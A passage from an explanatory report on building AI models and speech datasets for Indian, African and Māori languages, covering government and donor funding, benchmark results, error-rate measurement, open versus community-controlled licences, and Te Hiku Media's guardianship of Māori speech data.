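The IndiaAI Mission's budget of ₹10,370 crore (about $1.2 billion) covers data, skills and computing as well as models. The government asked cloud companies to reserve chips for Indian research and secured about 19,000, including 13,000 NVIDIA H100s, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. It then invited teams to propose models and received 67 proposals in the first call.

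In April 2025 the ministry chose Sarvam AI to build a model with 70 billion parameters, and soon afterwards it added three more start-ups, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai. In September it added eight teams, picked from more than 500 proposals. *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the largest award, ₹988 crore ($112 million), went to BharatGen, a non-profit consortium led by IIT Bombay.

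Most of this support seems to be computing time rather than cash. BharatGen can use 13,642 chips for a year, which *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* values at about $100 million:

13,642 × 8,760 hours = 119.5 million chip-hours

$100 million / 119.5 million = $0.84 per chip-hour

That is well below the $3 assumed for AI Singapore. Sarvam got 4,000 chips for six months, according to Particle News' *IndiaAI Mission Taps Sarvam AI*. If they ran continuously, they would provide about 17.5 million chip-hours, more than 1,300 times what AI Singapore needed to adapt both sizes of SEA-LION 4.8. The difference reflects how much more computing it takes to train a model from scratch than to adapt an existing one.

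The funding terms are less clear than the amounts. BharatGen's task is to build open-source models, which suits a consortium of public universities. Sarvam, a venture-backed private company, had to develop its model entirely within India. Its two main models are now open and available on Bhashini, so the public can keep them. It is harder to tell what the state gets if a subsidised company later becomes very valuable, or if a team fails to deliver.

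### Sarvam and Chariot-1

Sarvam had promised its model within six months, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India's First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* (2025), but it took about ten. In February 2026 the company launched two models instead of the planned one, with 30 and 105 billion parameters. Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI summit* reports that Sarvam compared the smaller one with Gemma, Qwen and other open models on mathematics and coding. The model was built mainly to perform better in languages such as Kannada and Odia, but those tests provide little evidence of whether it does.

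Outside evidence is better for Sarvam's other products. Arimbur and colleagues found that Sarvam's tokenizer needs far fewer tokens for Odia and Santali than GPT-4o's does. Pulikodan and colleagues compared speech recognition in 17 languages and found an average error rate of 33.9% for Sarvam's recogniser and 39.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. But about 70% of that difference comes from Manipuri, which had 20 minutes of test speech. The two systems were within about four percentage points of each other in 13 languages.

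The ministry launched Chariot-1 on 26 November 2026. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its language model has 11 billion parameters, of which it uses 4 billion for each token, and that two smaller versions run on laptops and phones. A second model turns text into speech. Sarvam's models came out nine months earlier, so the headline is wrong to call Chariot-1 the first. Chariot, the company that made it, was founded only in 2026 but counts as one of the Mission's first four teams. One of its founders, Suvrat Bhooshan, also founded Gan.ai, so Chariot has presumably taken Gan.ai's place among the four.

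Chariot-1 uses a shared alphabet for several Indian scripts. Most Indian scripts descend from the same ancient one, so their letters correspond even though they look different. The word for water, *jal*, is जल in Hindi and জল in Bengali, and an ordinary tokenizer treats these as unrelated. Chariot's system, IndicShift, converts 1,012 characters from 12 scripts into 350 shared letters. Both words become the same sequence, so what the model learns from one language can help with the other.

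IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that IndicShift uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer and improves performance in Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same amount of computing. These are the developers' own figures. The token savings also depend heavily on which OpenAI tokenizer they compared it with, because the newer one uses only a third as many tokens for Hindi as GPT-4's did. The 5% to 8% improvement is more persuasive, if it holds up, because it comes from a comparison with equal computing.

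The company also makes a speech recogniser. According to a company announcement in Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026), it is more accurate than every tested rival in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

### Are the national models worth building?

A common criticism is that general models already handle the big Indian languages well, so a weaker Indian one adds little. BharatGen's executives face a version of this criticism. "People keep asking when are we going to get a ChatGPT?" one of them told Shinde (2025) in *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*. They replied that they are instead aiming for a system that people can easily use, above all by voice. In Sarvam AI's *India’s Sovereign Large Language Model*, the company's founders add that their model should feel "familiar, not foreign"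 to citizens and that companies could use it without sending their data abroad.

The argument about voice has the most evidence behind it. Indian speech recognisers match or beat Gemini in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, and they are cheap to build compared with a large language model. The argument about data is weaker than it looks, because a company can keep its data in India by using a foreign model that runs on Indian computers. Sarvam itself sells access to foreign open-weight models, including Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi, on its own computers, as Sarvam AI's *Welcome to Model APIs Documentation* shows.

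That leaves independence as the main reason to train from scratch. India would keep the ability to build models even if American and Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs. This insurance is reasonable for a country of India's size to pay for, even if the models don't score higher on benchmarks. If the aim is to serve Santali speakers better, the government would probably achieve more by spending the same money on recordings and on adapting existing models.

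### Who is left out

The models differ widely in how many official languages they cover.

| Model | Purpose | Of the 22 official languages | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 | Translation | 22 | English |
| Sarvam-30B | Text generation | 22 | English |
| Indic-Transcribe-core | Speech recognition | 22 | English, Bhojpuri, Bhili |
| SraVaani | Speech recognition | 20 | English and 44 more |
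| Chariot-1 | Text and speech generation | 10 | English |

Chariot-1 leaves out 12 of India's 22 scheduled languages: Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali, Sindhi and Urdu. Its shared alphabet would be of little use for Urdu, whose script has a different origin. Covering all 22 languages doesn't guarantee accuracy in each, given the error rates in Konkani and Santali.

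The official list leaves out most of India's languages. The northeast has the largest concentration of them. The 2011 census counted 66 Tibeto-Burman languages, most of them spoken in that region, and their speakers make up just 1% of the country's population. In August 2026, a small private lab in the northeastern city of Shillong released a model for nine of the region's languages. *NE-BERT* (Nyalang, 2026) describes training the model on 4.4 million sentences in those languages, along with Hindi and English text. Of the nine, only Assamese and Meitei (also called Manipuri) are on the official list. The other seven are Garo, Khasi, Kokborok, Mizo, Nagamese, Nyishi and Pnar.

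Training NE-BERT, which has 149 million parameters, took 17 hours on a single chip and cost $7.31. The model can label or classify text but cannot write it. Its training text ranged from 1.35 million sentences in Meitei to 1,002 in Pnar. To stop the languages with more text from taking up the whole vocabulary, Nyalang counted each Pnar and Kokborok sentence 100 times when building the tokenizer. Nyalang then trained the model without this repetition so that it would not memorise the few sentences in those languages.

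The first test was to guess hidden tokens in new sentences. Nyalang reports the results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. NE-BERT averaged 2.21, and mBERT, the general model from 2018 that Zheng adapted, averaged 2.77. But mBERT did better in Assamese and Meitei.

This measure favors mBERT, which splits a Meitei word into 4.2 tokens on average, compared with 1.5 for NE-BERT. A hidden fragment is easier to guess when the rest of the word is visible. Nyalang also reports the results in bits per character, which adjusts for the number of tokens. In bits per character, where lower is better, NE-BERT is ahead in all nine languages, with an average of 0.36 against 0.60.

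The second test was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, after a little fine-tuning.

| Model | Khasi | Mizo | Nagamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| NE-BERT | 87.7% | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| mBERT | 82.3% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| IndicBERT-V2 | 80.1% | 55.7% | 41.7% |
| MuRIL | 61.2% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

AI4Bharat's IndicBERT-V2 and Google's MuRIL did worse than mBERT in Khasi, Mizo and Nagamese, even though they are larger and, unlike mBERT, were designed specifically for Indian languages. A model that suits India's official languages can therefore be a poor choice for Indians who speak other languages. The test sets had only 53 sentences for Khasi, 50 for Mizo and 22 for Nagamese, so the exact percentages are unreliable, though a 15-point lead in Nagamese is probably not all due to chance.

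Nyalang did not compare NE-BERT with any current chatbot, and one may well label Khasi nouns better. But a chatbot would cost more to run, and a model of NE-BERT's size can sort complaints or search documents on an ordinary computer. The $7.31 also excludes finding the text, which was the hard part. Four languages supplied 98% of that text, and Nyalang now hopes to work with native speakers to collect at least 10,000 sentences each in Pnar and Kokborok.

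## Africa: speech datasets paid for by foundations and companies

Many people in Africa speak languages that they rarely write, so researchers there, like those in India, have often collected speech before text. *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025) traces the shortage of text to decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, the media and government. Some languages still lack keyboards, spell-checkers or a standard spelling. Another reason to collect speech is that people who cannot read can use voice services.

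Recordings were scarce too. Kenya has more than 60 languages, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50 of them have no public digital data. Some of the African speech already available to developers consisted of Bible readings, which help little in training a speech recogniser to transcribe speech about crops or medicine.

Two of the largest African speech collections, African Next Voices and WAXAL, have relied mainly on the Gates Foundation and American technology companies for funding, whereas India's government pays for much of the speech collection there.

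### African Next Voices

The Gates Foundation gave African Next Voices $2.2 million, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, and Meta also contributed. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reports that by September 2025, teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. The Gates grant alone comes to about $240 per hour.

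In Kenya, a team led by Maseno University recorded speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. Local organisers, often respected community figures, recruited the speakers, who installed a phone app and gave consent before creating a profile. In about a fifth of the recordings, people read sentences aloud. In the rest, they answered a question or described a picture for up to 90 seconds. Farming is the largest topic, with about 1,100 of the 3,005 hours.

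Speakers earned 2,000 shillings ($16) for each hour of accepted speech, and transcribers earned 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour. The speakers therefore received about $48,000 in total, a small part of what such a project costs. Some speakers were reluctant to give their identity numbers, and many expected cash as soon as they finished recording.

The speakers differ from the people who most need a voice service. About 64% had been to college or university, and fewer than 3% had only primary schooling. The team wanted each age group to supply at least 15% of the speakers, but struggled to recruit people over 50. The app also failed on older, cheap phones, which kept some poorer people out. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings may be less accurate for an elderly farmer than it is on average.

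The University of Pretoria led the South African work. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho, Setswana, Xitsonga, Tshivenda and isiNdebele. Speakers signed contracts, proved their identity and recorded mostly at home, in sessions of up to 20 minutes. Pay varied by language. Native speakers wrote at least 2,000 prompts in each language without translating from English. Other prompts came from sources such as a farming magazine and a manual for goat keepers.

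Data Science Nigeria covered Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and worked with RobotsMali on Bambara. According to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025), the Bambara team sought uniform speech, with little regional variation or mixing of languages, to simplify training. That gives developers a useful baseline but leaves out much of what callers would say.

### WAXAL

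Google Research backed WAXAL, a speech dataset that African universities and organisations recorded between 2021 and 2024. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organisation, collected speech in 19 languages for speech recognition. Speakers described pictures in their own words, a method also used in India's Project Vaani, which *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites. Separate studio recordings for building artificial voices bring the total to 27 languages.

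| | Kenya | South Africa | WAXAL (recognition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Hours | 3,005 | about 3,000 | about 14,100 |
| Hours with transcripts | most | all | 2,340 |
| Speakers | about 4,700 | about 2,350 | over 5,000 |
| Pay for speakers | $16 an hour | varies by language | not published |

All the speakers gave informed consent. WAXAL's transcribers earned well above the local hourly average, though Diack and colleagues give no amounts.

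All three collections use CC BY 4.0, the same open licence as Vaani. The Kenyan and South African teams add statements against uses such as surveillance and voice cloning. The licence allows any use that gives credit, so these statements may be hard to enforce, though privacy law could still protect the speakers.

WAXAL's African partners kept full ownership of the data they collected, so they can also offer it on other terms. However, they cannot withdraw the permission they have already given.

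### From recordings to a working recogniser

Developers usually fine-tune an existing speech model on recordings paired with transcripts. The model's encoder turns short slices of sound into numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into text.

CTC decoders, the simplest kind, assign a letter or a blank to each slice, merge repeated letters and then delete the blanks. For the Acholi word *kacato*, the slices might come out as "k k – a c c – a a t – o", where the dashes are blanks. Other decoders write one token after another, as a chatbot does. They can be more accurate but sometimes repeat the same text over and over. One small model correctly transcribed the start of a recording in Soga, a Ugandan language, and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times.

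The developers then test the model on speakers who are not in its training data. When Diack and colleagues removed speakers who appeared in both the training and test sets, error rates rose by 2 to 3 percentage points because the models had partly learned individual voices.

The usual measure is the word error rate, as in the Indian tests. Suppose a caller says "the goat has not eaten since yesterday" and the system writes "the goats has eaten since yesterday morning". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, and the correct sentence has seven words:

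WER = 100 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 7 = 43%.

Losing "not" could lead to bad advice, while the "goats" error is harmless, but the word error rate counts them the same. Small mistakes also raise the rate more in languages with long words. In an isiZulu example from Marivate and colleagues, the model wrote *zenkampani* instead of *zezinkampani*. Only two letters were missing, but one of the four words was wrong, so the word error rate was 25%. The character error rate, which counts letters and spaces instead of words, would be 5%.

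### What fine-tuning achieved

The clearest before-and-after figures come from *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Meta's Omnilingual model on WAXAL. For each of seven languages, the table shows the model's word error rate before fine-tuning, after training on the other 18 languages, and after training on the language itself.

| Language | Before | Trained on the other 18 | Trained on its own |
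|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 28.5 | 75.5 | 11.7 |
| Lingala | 43.7 | 59.6 | 29.7 |
| Ewe | 57.2 | 96.7 | 28.7 |
| Fula | 58.4 | 87.1 | 38.6 |
| Acholi | 64.8 | 90.8 | 33.0 |
| Tigrinya | 74.3 | 92.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolaytta | 81.3 | 87.2 | 35.8 |

Training on a language's own recordings cut the average error rate from 58 to 31. Training only on the other languages made the model worse every time, probably because it lost what it had learned about the missing language. A larger Omnilingual model given ten transcribed examples in its prompt still had an average error rate 19 points higher than the models trained on each language. A model trained on several languages might still be a better starting point for training on a small amount of new data. Olufemi and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer, which is the subject of *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026).

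Across all 19 languages, the fine-tuned models averaged 31.5, compared with 52.3 for the best general model that covers them all. Results ranged from 11.2 in Luganda to 69.2 in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. In Lingala, another of Meta's models, MMS, matched the fine-tuned model without using any WAXAL data.

Diack and colleagues report a 58% reduction in errors for OpenAI's Whisper. That figure overstates the benefit of the data, because Whisper supports only four of the 19 languages and began with an error rate of 122.5. MMS is a fairer baseline, and its average error rate fell from 51 to 40 in the 17 languages it could already transcribe.

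Even after fine-tuning, their Whisper model had error rates of 93 in Amharic and 106 in Malagasy. They partly blame its tokenizer, which can split an Amharic character into meaningless pieces. But Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Whisper on the same collection and got error rates of 30 in Amharic and 19 in Malagasy. The two teams cleaned and scored the text somewhat differently, but hardly enough to explain such a gap, so the training method probably caused more of the errors than the tokenizer did.

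### Read speech, spontaneous speech and specialist subjects

A model trained only on read speech does badly on natural speech. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on an older South African collection of read speech and another on Swivuriso, then tested each model on both datasets.

| Trained on | Errors on Swivuriso | Errors on the older collection |
|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | 24% | 29% |
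| Older collection | 71% | 14% |

Swivuriso is more than five times as large, which probably explains part of its advantage. The variety of its recordings, which include spontaneous speech on many subjects, also matters.

After fine-tuning on spontaneous speech, Olufemi and colleagues' Omnilingual model did worse on read speech. Its average error rate in six languages rose from 36.7 to 42.0 on FLEURS, a test of people reading sentences from Wikipedia. FLEURS may have been in Omnilingual's original training data, which would have lowered the error rate before fine-tuning. Still, tuning a model on picture descriptions may not improve its captions for news broadcasts.

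Each additional hour of recorded speech tends to improve a model less than the one before. Marivate and colleagues' models had an average error rate of 26.9% across the seven South African languages with 50 hours of training speech per language, 19.6% with 150 hours and 17.9% with 250 hours. The models with more data also trained for longer, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of the extra recordings. A funder is likely to achieve more by recording the first 100 hours in one language than by adding 100 hours to another that already has 200.

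Swivuriso contains more than 500 hours each on health and farming, but its published error rates are not broken down by subject, so it is unclear how well a model trained on it would handle the names of drugs or livestock diseases. Olufemi and colleagues warn that error rates are still too high for use in healthcare without further checks.

Diack and colleagues tried to measure whether the errors changed the meaning. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare transcripts from one fine-tuned model with the correct ones and score each 1 if the meaning was preserved, 0.5 if it was partly preserved and 0 if it was lost. The average was 0.67. Native speakers checked Gemini's scores using a similar scale, but only on 99 examples in Akan and Amharic.

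Another gap is speech that mixes languages, which is common in African cities. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of datasets, found data for 111 African languages but only three datasets made to capture such mixing. Eleven others contain African-accented English, so developers have more material for recognising a Nigerian's English than for recognising a sentence that switches between English and Yoruba.

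### Masakhane as a network and a funder

Many of the researchers behind these collections have links to Masakhane, a pan-African network of researchers, engineers, linguists and community members. The network now also distributes money. In January 2026, according to iAfrica, its new Masakhane African Languages Hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages, with funds from Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' development programmes.

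The Masakhane African Languages Hub's next call, LINGUA Africa, also had Microsoft's support. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports that it offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and cloud computing credits worth up to $400,000. The Hub counted more than 800 applications, of which 26 succeeded. Small teams need the credits, but they can spend them only with Microsoft or Google, and switching providers later takes time and money.

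The winning projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* include a maternal health dataset in five languages at Makerere University, a legal model for Somali and a collection of Tanzanian Sign Language. Five of the 26 lead organisations are based in the United States, France or the United Arab Emirates. Many of the projects are meant to produce a service as well as a dataset, which should make it easier to see whether the recordings help anyone.

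### Nigeria's N-ATLaS

N-ATLaS, which the Nigerian government supports, is an 8-billion-parameter text model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3. Its training data included about 200,000 instruction examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test. Native speakers wrote 100 questions, mostly on Nigerian population and health statistics, in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

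| Model | English | Average of the four Nigerian languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 9.2 |
| N-ATLaS 8B | 15 | 9.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 6.2 |

N-ATLaS, which runs on one modest chip, is far behind GPT-5.6, but in the Nigerian languages it matched a Qwen model with about 30 times as many parameters. The gaps between the three weaker models are small enough to be due to chance.

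The questions are also a poor test of what N-ATLaS was made for. Official statistics are rare in training text, and 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. Fine-tuning on conversations would not teach a model those figures. The eight models in the study averaged 20% on the Nigerian questions in English, compared with about 50% when the same questions were about Britain or the United States. Letting the models answer in English hardly helped, which suggests that they lacked the facts rather than skill in the language. Retrieving the figures from the survey would help more here than further language training.

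Afolabi and colleagues did not test the original Llama 3, so their results don't show how much the Nigerian data improved it. They also did not measure how well N-ATLaS writes, translates or holds a conversation.

### The dispute over open release

The speech collections are open, so a small Kenyan company can use them for free. Google and Meta can too, and they have far more computing power to profit from them. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) argues that open release exposes African developers to competition from better-equipped foreign companies.

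The Esethu licence lets anyone use the data for research but reserves free commercial use for African organisations. Others have to pay, and the revenue funds more data and local jobs. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) gives easier terms to people in Africa and other developing countries, and requires users elsewhere to share benefits. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African technical vocabulary, uses NOODL. Esethu's designers also drew on Māori licences, the best known of which is Te Hiku Media's in New Zealand.

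The main objection to restrictions is that they reduce use, including by the people they are meant to help. WAXAL gives this some support. Within months of its release, Olufemi and colleagues had published more than 100 models trained on it, without negotiating with any of the partners that own the data. Developers also combine datasets, and a single restrictive source can limit use of the whole collection. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) first listed its Yoruba sentences under an open licence but later had to exclude commercial use, because some sentences came from material with non-commercial terms and could no longer be separated from the project's own.

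Tiered licences are also hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that a company trained a model on a particular recording. Esethu's first speech dataset has only nine hours of recordings from eight people, too little to show whether large companies would pay.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which introduces Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, names African Next Voices among the data projects that Meta supported. Meta then released the recogniser, and Olufemi and colleagues used it for their most accurate models. They also built models on Meta's MMS, which has a non-commercial licence. Those models carry the same restriction, even though the African recordings do not. An African start-up can therefore sell a service trained on WAXAL, but not one that uses those MMS models.

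Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate helped to write the new NOODL licence, but Swivuriso, a dataset they also worked on, has the ordinary open licence. Marivate and colleagues say they wanted openness but concede that standard licences do little for community control. An open licence seems a reasonable choice for a large collection meant to support many uses, but a stricter one makes more sense for material that a community would not want in a commercial product, such as recordings of sacred stories.

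### When a grant ends

The recordings will remain available after the grants end because Hugging Face and other sites hold copies. But the projects may lose their staff and equipment. Someone has to pay the people who correct transcripts, keep the recording app working and retrain models when a better base model appears. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare call data collection "only step one" and want researchers to have continued access to computing.

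WAXAL has about 11,760 hours of speech without transcripts. Transcribing it would cost about $450,000, not including checking, at the rate Kenya's transcribers received and assuming that rate was per hour of audio. Developers can still use this speech in the early stages of training, but not for ordinary fine-tuning.

In February 2025 a group of donors pledged $10 million for African languages in AI, but the Gates Foundation's Zameer Brey told Devex (*Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*) that the work would take $50 million over four years. The Gates Foundation also paid for most of African Next Voices and supports both of Masakhane's 2026 calls, so a change in its priorities would affect several projects at once. Selling speech recognisers to users such as hospitals and phone companies would make the work less dependent on one donor, but it would favour languages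 with many paying customers.

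## New Zealand: Māori speech data under Māori control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the northern town of Kaitaia, rejects the open licences that most African speech projects use. It has built its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings that it does not release, and anyone who wants to use them has to ask.

Five tribes of the far north own the station, which began in 1990. Their caution stems from the suppression of their language. In 1867 the government required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils who spoke te reo. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the share of Māori who spoke the language later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Te reo did not become an official language until 1987.

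### Recording 310 hours in ten days

In 2016 Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, set out to interview native speakers in their nineties and publish a transcript with each interview. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the recordings, but many learners could read it aloud. Te Hiku therefore asked people to record themselves reading sentences that covered all the sounds of the language, so each recording already had a transcript.

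Te Hiku contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the one that recorded the most. Its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, told the Northern Advocate, a local newspaper, that about 200 hours should be enough. In ten days, some 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. The prize comes to at most $16 per hour of speech, about what each Kenyan speaker earned in African Next Voices, but only the winning group received any money.

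### How Te Hiku tests its recogniser

Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt DeepSpeech, an open model from the Mozilla Foundation, and reported 86% accuracy. It has since moved to NVIDIA's version of Conformer, a newer design that looks for patterns in short stretches of sound and across the whole recording. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who work at Te Hiku, report that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The 27% error rate is higher than the first model's 86% accuracy would suggest, probably because the test was different. Because the data and the design changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

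NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that the model is 92% accurate for te reo and 82% accurate for speech that mixes te reo with English. If accuracy means the share of words the model gets right, its error rate is more than twice as high for mixed speech.

The error rates are measured on sentences that Te Hiku selected and transcribed itself. Two or three language specialists then read the output and can stop a release even when the error rate has improved. In one case, the model kept leaving out text when a second person started to speak. The engineers joined clips of different speakers to make new training examples, which mostly fixed the problem and lowered the error rate.

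But the specialists found that the new model had become worse at the local dialect. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Earlier models had handled this correctly, but the new one transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is roughly "dance forward" and makes no sense. The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, since English speakers normally write an "h" sound as "h". The team then added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between the two languages. This reduced the problem enough for the team to release the model, and the error rate fell further.

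The same model also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists were willing to release it with that fault because either word was grammatical. They could not have learned from an average error rate which fault mattered more to the tribes that own the station.

The evidence for Te Hiku's pronunciation scores is weaker. Watson, Allen and colleagues (2023), a team from the University of Auckland and Te Hiku, compared automatic scores with those of trained markers for 304 people giving a *pepeha*, a short formal introduction. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, which may be good enough for practice at home but not for marking an exam.

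### What the Kaitiakitanga licence says

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) sets out the main terms of the Kaitiakitanga licence, which apply to both the data and tools made from it.

| Subject | What the licence provides |
|---|---|
| Te Hiku's role | It looks after the data as a guardian and does not own them. |
| Access | Te Hiku does not release the data openly. It decides on requests according to *tikanga*, Māori custom. |
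| Use | Any use must respect the *mana*, or standing, of the people the data came from. |
| Benefit | Any benefit goes back to the source of the data and supports Te Hiku's work for the language. |
| Changes | Te Hiku can revise the licence as it sees fit. |

Separate versions of the Kaitiakitanga License cover Te Hiku Media's products. Other developers can use its models through the Papa Reo API, an online service, if they sign a binding agreement. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), they must promise not to use the API for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data or for building their own collections of Māori language. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

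Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes recordings on the learner's phone. If learners choose to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings and the scores, and may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research.

Te Hiku holds the 310 hours of recordings as a guardian. One contributor recalled its promise as "we look after it, but you still own your audio". If a company wanted the recordings for a voice assistant, Te Hiku would have to consider whether the assistant would serve the people who recorded them. It could refuse at any price, and if it agreed, the company would have to pass benefits back to Māori. An ordinary owner could sell the recordings outright. Under CC BY, the licence used by India's Vaani and Africa's WAXAL, the company could take them and would only have to credit the source.

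The licence's terms are broad. A company cannot know in advance what Te Hiku will regard as respectful or how much benefit is enough, and Te Hiku can change the rules. This lets Te Hiku deal with uses nobody has thought of yet, but makes the licence a risky basis for a large investment.

### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

The licence puts into practice Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves and their culture. Kukutai, a founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, stresses that the right belongs to groups. Privacy law protects individuals, and a company could in principle get consent from each of 2,500 speakers without Māori as a people having a say.

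The argument for Māori control rests on the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. The law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and the network and the national forum of tribal leaders say that data are too. But Kukutai writes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku therefore has to rely mainly on contracts.

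In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance applied the same idea internationally by publishing the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four FAIR requirements while the people it came from gain nothing and have no say. The CARE guidance has no legal force and does not specify who may decide on a people's behalf. Te Hiku's licence turns the first two CARE principles into terms that users must accept.

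### Te Hiku's objections to outside companies

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that some Indigenous groups have moved to protect their information from commercial use. Jones objects that such use would make Māori buy their own language back. When Duolingo, an American language-learning company, sought Māori data, he said the sellers would be "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths". His economic point, that volunteers would supply the data and the company would keep the profit, is sounder than the literal charge, since Duolingo itself did not beat anyone for speaking Māori. Te Hiku also built its own site for its archive, partly because Google's terms let Google make derivative works from uploaded material.

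In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, the open speech recogniser that several of the Indian and African teams tested or adapted. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo, more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected, asking who had given the developers the right to make something new from Indigenous data and then release it to everyone. Willison (2023) quoted this passage in a post of the same name.

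Te Hiku had a bigger complaint about Whisper than its poor quality. According to a summary on the site Best of AI, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku fine-tuned the model for te reo and New Zealand English and greatly reduced its errors, but said it would not use such a model in its products.

The licence gives Te Hiku little power over a case like this because it binds only people who sign it or get data from Te Hiku, and a developer who copies a broadcast from the web has done neither. Copyright might help, but a court would have to decide whether training infringes it. A developer also can't simply delete the Māori part of a trained model, because all the recordings have shaped the same parameters. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the Hugging Face user mmitchell asked for Whisper to be retrained without te reo. Even if OpenAI did that, copies people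 had already downloaded would still work.

### How the recogniser compares with general models

No published test appears to compare Te Hiku's recogniser with a current general model on the same recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) used a conversation that mixes English, te reo and Chinese languages, but the conversation lasted under ten minutes and had one main speaker. The paper also cites an error rate of 9.3% for Whisper in English on a common benchmark. Te Hiku's 92% accuracy in te reo is in the same range, which suggests that the system is usable, though the recordings are not comparable.

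FLEURS, the public test of read speech, includes Māori and would allow a direct comparison, but Te Hiku has questioned how its makers, too, got their Indigenous data. Scoop reports that Jones wants developers to judge systems by Māori standards instead of a global benchmark written by people who don't know the language. The dialect error illustrates this concern. Te Hiku could meet both concerns by running open-weight models on its private test recordings, on its own computers, and publishing the scores. Closed models are harder to test this way because Te Hiku would have to send the recordings to their makers.

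### Is community control worth its costs?

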